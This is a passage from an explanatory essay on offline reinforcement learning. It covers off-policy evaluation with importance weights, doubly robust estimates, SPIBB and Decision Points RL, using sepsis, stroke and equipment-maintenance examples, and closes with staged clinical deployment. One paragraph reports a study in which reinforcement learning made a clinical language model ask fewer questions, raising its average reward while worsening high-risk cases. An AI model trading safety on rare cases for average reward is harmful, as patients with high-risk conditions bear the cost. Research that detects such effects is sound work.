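| 0.05 | 870 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 85 | 47% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 416% |

For small changes, chi-squared distance is about twice the KL divergence, so the 870 runs correspond to about 0.025 nats per step. But a KL limit doesn't guarantee that the records will be useful for evaluating the student. The student that raised a one-in-a-million outcome to 1% was 0.082 nats from its teacher, yet 10,000 logged decisions would be about as useful for evaluating it as 99 of the student's own. An operator who plans to rely on the records should measure the chi-squared distance too.

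If a plant follows its manual exactly, its logs contain no repairs at grade 4, and weighting the logged data can't show what those repairs would have cost. The plant has to try some to find out. Adding 2% noise to the teacher for training doesn't help, because the technicians never took the actions that the noise adds.

### What hospital records can support

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a sepsis policy on 80% of a group of 19,275 intensive-care patients and evaluated it on the other 3,855. Every four hours, the policy deterministically picked one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, so a patient's record counted in the evaluation only if the clinicians had made all the same choices. On average, 25 of the 3,855 records met this condition. Those patients also had shorter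 stays, at 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for the whole group.

Closeness alone didn't solve this. A policy that always took the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients, because clinicians' choices vary. Gottesman and colleagues recommend policies that resemble physicians' practice and also spread probability over several treatments. This conflicts with the entropy constraint that Nazari and colleagues use, which makes students predictable and so easier to work with, but harder to evaluate from records.

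With so few matches, an estimator can rank policies absurdly. One ranked never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the other policies, including the clinicians' own, because the only patients who matched that policy were those who had needed neither. A popular shortcut is also unreliable. Researchers plot death rates against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the new policy recommends, and take it as a good sign if the death rate is lowest where the gap is zero. Gottesman and colleagues got much the same curve for a policy that picks doses at random.

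An operator can rely less on the weights by also using a model of the outcomes. A *doubly robust* estimate starts from the model's predictions and applies the weights only to its errors. Suppose the model predicts a cost of 1 for a repair at grade 4 and 6 for a replacement, which gives an average of 3.5 under the student's policy. The logged repairs cost 0.33 less than predicted. They make up 10% of the records and have a weight of 5, so the correction lowers the estimate by 0.1 × 5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.17, to the correct 3.33. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) used such estimates to choose new policies for Mountain Car, a simulated driving task. They led to much larger improvements than plain importance weighting, which could not be used to accept policies that differed much from the old one.

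None of these estimators can separate a treatment that caused a good outcome from one that went to healthier patients. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied the choice of drugs against blood clots after a stroke, using 44,894 patients from a Korean registry. Each patient's record had only two decisions, yet the effective sample size was 0.21% of the total, or about 94 patients. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the return of a fixed policy. With one reward, the learned policy beat the physicians by 0.0101, where the full range of the disability scale counts as 1. The p-value was 0.0002, so the gain looked small but real.

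But most of that reward was the patient's disability three months later, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee subtracted the outcomes predicted from each patient's condition on arrival, and the gain fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain. The correction may itself remove about a quarter of any real benefit, but that is much less than the three-quarters drop in the gain. Rhee also found that the training programs' estimates of their own policies' values were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation, so an operator should never accept a policy based on its own training estimate.

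### Adopting a policy only if its lower bound wins

Even an unbiased estimate can favour a bad policy by luck. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, proposed the following rule:

1. Put a fifth of the logged runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find a single candidate policy, one that seems likely to pass the test.
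3. Use the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's return at, say, 95% confidence.
4. Adopt the candidate if this bound beats the old policy's return. Otherwise, keep the old policy.

The data is split because searching for a policy and testing it on the same data makes a bad policy more likely to pass. If two bad policies each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can reach 10%, and a search through thousands of policies will almost certainly find one that passes by luck.

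With few runs, the search also tends to find a candidate that does very well on the training set but then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore search only among mixtures of the old policy (the teacher) and a new one, as in conservative policy iteration. If the new policy's share α is 0.5, an action that had probability 0.4 ends up between 0.2 and 0.7. The forward KL from the teacher is then at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per decision. This bound serves a purely statistical purpose here, and the program chooses α by cross-validation. In Mountain Car, this approach cut the number of runs needed for a guaranteed improvement from 900 to 400.

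Those figures rely on a bound that assumes almost nothing about the weighted returns. A bootstrap bound, which resamples the data to see how much the average varies, needed as few as 50 runs. Its true error rate can exceed the stated one, though it didn't in the tests. At an allowed error rate of 5%, the procedure wrongly passed a policy less than 0.6% of the time in Mountain Car, and never in a small grid or an advertising task. The advertising task used data from a large company, but the researchers measured the results in simulation rather than in deployment.

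An operator can repeat the procedure as new runs come in, but the chances of error add up. The original paper put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over any number of rounds at no more than twice the single-round rate. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to $k$ times the single-round rate for $k$ rounds. Ten rounds at 5% could therefore carry a risk of up to 50%, and an operator who wants to keep the overall risk within 5% can run each of the ten tests at 0.5%. The correction also applies to *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), which repeatedly uses the same rule on a driving agent with the expectation that its performance will rise steadily. That paper also compares the candidate's lower bound with a plain estimate for the current policy, without allowing for error in that estimate.

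### Copying the teacher where the data are thin

High-confidence policy improvement weights whole runs, so it needs short runs or very small changes. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, cite a result that the data it requires grow exponentially with the length of the run. Their own method, SPIBB, counts how often each action occurs in each state of the records. If the count $n(s,a)$ is below a threshold $N$, the student has to copy the teacher's probability:

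$$\pi_S(a\mid s)=\pi_T(a\mid s)\quad\text{if } n(s,a)<N.$$

The student can give the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action looks best. Suppose $N$ is 50 and, at grade 4, the technicians replaced 900 machines, repaired 90 and left 10 to wait. If repairing looks best, the student waits 1% of the time, as the technicians did, and repairs the other 99%. A looser variant may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it, so here it would stop waiting altogether. This variant has no guarantee, although it did better than the strict version in most tests.

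SPIBB's advantage is that it avoids very bad policies. Laroche and colleagues ran an experiment on a small grid 100,000 times, with new data each time. Ordinary learning beat the teacher on average but sometimes produced a terrible policy, even from large datasets, because some actions appeared in the data only once or twice and happened to turn out well. The looser SPIBB variant beat the teacher even when averaged over only its worst 1% of runs. In other tests with a poor teacher and few records, SPIBB was too cautious, and ordinary learning did better.

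The experiments used thresholds such as 5, 10 and 20, far below what the theorem requires. For the maintenance problem, with six grades, four actions, a discount of 0.9 and 95% confidence, limiting the possible loss to a tenth of the maximum return takes a threshold of about 3.5 million. A predicted gain can offset part of that possible loss, but the evidence that SPIBB works in practice still comes from its tests.

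SPIBB also needs the teacher's action probabilities, which an operator with only records doesn't have. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves guarantees for probabilities estimated from the same records, in problems with finitely many states. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, found that using estimated probabilities made SPIBB's worst results on a grid noticeably worse. This doesn't contradict the guarantees, which are loose enough to allow a large drop in performance.

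### Changing only well-recorded decisions

Sharma and colleagues avoid estimating the old policy's probabilities by handing uncertain decisions back to the people who already make them. Their method, Decision Points RL, lets the student act in a state only if at least one action there satisfies

$$n(s,a)\ge N\quad\text{and}\quad \hat Q_T(s,a)\ge\hat V_T(s).$$

$\hat Q_T(s,a)$ is the average return in the records after someone took action $a$ in state $s$. $\hat V_T(s)$ is the average return after reaching state $s$, whatever action was taken there. A state is a decision point if it has a qualifying action. In all other states, the student *defers*, and the technician decides as usual.

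In the grade-4 records, waiting is too rare to qualify, and replacement did worse than average. Only repair qualifies, so the student always repairs. If $N$ were 100 instead of 50, the 90 repairs would be too few to qualify, and the student would defer. Where several actions qualify, the method plans from one decision point to the next, with the old policy acting in between.

Decision Points RL counts how often an action appears in the records, not how often each situation that follows it appears. Suppose an action can lead to a thousand different situations, each of which appears once in the records, and nearly all of them end well. A method that penalises unfamiliar states will avoid the action, but Decision Points RL averages the thousand outcomes and chooses it.

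Sharma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$,

$$J(\pi_S)-J(\pi_T)\ \ge\ -\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac1N\ln\frac{C}{\epsilon}}.$$

$V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, γ is the discount, and $C$ is the number of state-action pairs that occur at least $N$ times. The proof starts from the performance difference lemma. Where the student defers, the average advantage is zero. Where it acts, its action did at least as well as average in $N$ or more records, so the true advantage is unlikely to be far below zero. This holds for all $C$ pairs at once, whichever states the student visits. (The last line of the proof has $2N$, but the steps before it give $N$.) SPIBB's guarantee, by contrast, gets weaker as the total number of states and actions grows, even if most of them never appear in the records.

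The theorem still demands a lot of data. Suppose 100 pairs qualify, the discount is 0.9, and the operator wants 95% confidence that any loss is below a tenth of $V_{\max}$. Then

$$N\ \ge\ \left(\frac{1}{0.1\times0.1}\right)^2\ln\frac{100}{0.05}\ \approx\ 76{,}000.$$

Few plants or hospitals have 76,000 records of one action in one situation. The requirement is high partly because the method accepts any action whose estimated value is at least average. An operator could instead require an action to beat the average by $V_{\max}\sqrt{\ln(C/\epsilon)/N}$, and the same proof would then rule out any loss with the same confidence. With 1,000 records per situation-action pair, that margin is 9% of $V_{\max}$. The student would miss smaller improvements, but 1,000 records is realistic for common decisions.

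### The test on patients with low blood pressure

Sharma and colleagues also tried their method on records of intensive-care patients with hypotension (low blood pressure). The student chose among 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Patients' measurements vary continuously, so this version counts records from patients whose condition was similar enough to the current patient's. With $N$ at 50, the student deferred in more than 95% of cases. Unlike SPIBB and two other methods, it had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' behaviour.

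This value is an estimate from the records of 1,000 patients, none of whom were treated using the policy. The estimate is doubly robust and depends on a model of the clinicians' choices, which Sharma and colleagues expect to be inaccurate in places. The theorem doesn't give a useful guarantee. At $N=50$ and a discount of 0.9, its bound on the loss for continuous measurements is at least 1.7 times $V_{\max}$, but no policy can lose more than $V_{\max}$ anyway. The 50 records may also contain less information than the proof assumes, because the proof allows only one record per patient and the method in practice counts several.

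Deferring makes the policy easier to evaluate, because a deferred decision leaves a run's importance weight unchanged. The test patients had about 58 recorded decisions each, so a student that acts on 5% of them changes about three. If the clinicians already chose the recommended treatment one time in five, each of those three decisions divides the effective sample size by five, which reduces 1,000 patients to about eight. A student that made such a choice at all 58 decisions would leave no usable sample. Even eight is very few, so the estimate depends heavily on its model.

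### Nats or a list of changes

Limiting the number of changed decisions rules out a student that shifts every probability slightly, which a limit on average distance would allow. An operator can also read a changed decision, such as "repair at grade 4 instead of replacing", and object to it, which isn't possible with an average distance of 0.3 nats.

A count of changes gives a weekly change the same weight as one that comes up once in ten years, and a harmless change the same weight as a dangerous one. It can also make the method seem more transparent than it is. In the hypotension test, the student works out its advice case by case from stored records, so there is no list of the 5% of cases in which it acts. Sharma and colleagues expect physicians to review these changes much faster than other methods' recommendations, but they report no test with physicians. An operator who wants a list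 would have to group similar cases into named situations and show the old action, the new action, the number of records and the estimated gain for each.

People should probably approve the list, since they can understand it. The distance is still worth calculating, because it determines how much an operator can learn about the student from the old records.

### Silent trials, staged use and prospective trials

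Zhao argues that a high score on historical data is not evidence that a policy will improve care. The survey recommends moving on to silent deployment, then limited decision support and controlled prospective trials, as far as the risks permit.

In a silent trial, the student makes recommendations on live cases, but nobody acts on them. The trial shows whether the data arrive in time, how often the student disagrees with current practice, and whether live cases resemble the records. A machine maintained under the manual reaches grade 4 about once every 18 weeks, so a plant with 50 machines would collect about 100 disagreements in 36 weeks. But a silent trial can't show whether the student's choices turn out better, because the technicians still follow their own. It also doesn't reach the states that only the student's choices would produce.

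In the next stage, staff see the student's recommendations and may accept, modify, delay or ignore them. This changes the policy being tested, which Zhao treats as a joint policy of the clinicians and the program. A study should therefore specify when staff can override the student and how the analysis will handle overrides. A student that appears to perform well in the records could do little for patients if clinicians ignore it in the cases where it would help.

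To compare outcomes directly, the plant could run a prospective trial in which technicians repair a randomly chosen tenth of its grade-4 machines. The costs, 0.67 and 6, are so far apart that a few dozen repairs should show which option is cheaper. If the plant has always followed its manual, its logs lack these repairs, so the trial would also let the operator evaluate later students from records. Rare accidents take much longer to rule out. After 3,000 repairs without an accident, the operator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000.

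The operator also needs to measure results on rare cases separately, because an average can hide them. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a language model on simulated clinical tasks in which it could ask for findings before choosing an action. When training started from a model that already gathered information carefully, reinforcement learning raised the average reward by making the model ask fewer questions, but it also made the model worse on high-risk cases. The experiments are weak evidence of how large such harm would be in a hospital, because the patients were simulated and the held-out set for the diagnosis task contained only two high-risk cases. They do show that a small test set can easily miss the harm.

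Zhao describes prospective evaluations in healthcare as scarce, but some work has gone beyond analysing existing records. The survey cites a study of anaesthesia control in human volunteers and HeartSteps, a line of research on phone-based support for physical activity that helped establish micro-randomised trials. These trials randomise many small decisions, such as whether to send a particular message, which is reasonable when a bad decision leads to only one unwanted notification. Zhao would require more evidence beforehand and closer oversight for a drug or a device.

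The operator has to keep checking after adoption, because patients, staff and equipment change and the student's actions affect which states occur. Zhao recommends tracking the student's actions, the outcomes for different groups, the overrides and the quality of the data, and responding to a material change with a review, a return to the old policy or a new trial. The operator should decide in advance what change would trigger a response. For example, a plant could agree to go back to its manual if any quarter has more breakdowns than the worst quarter in its ten years of records.
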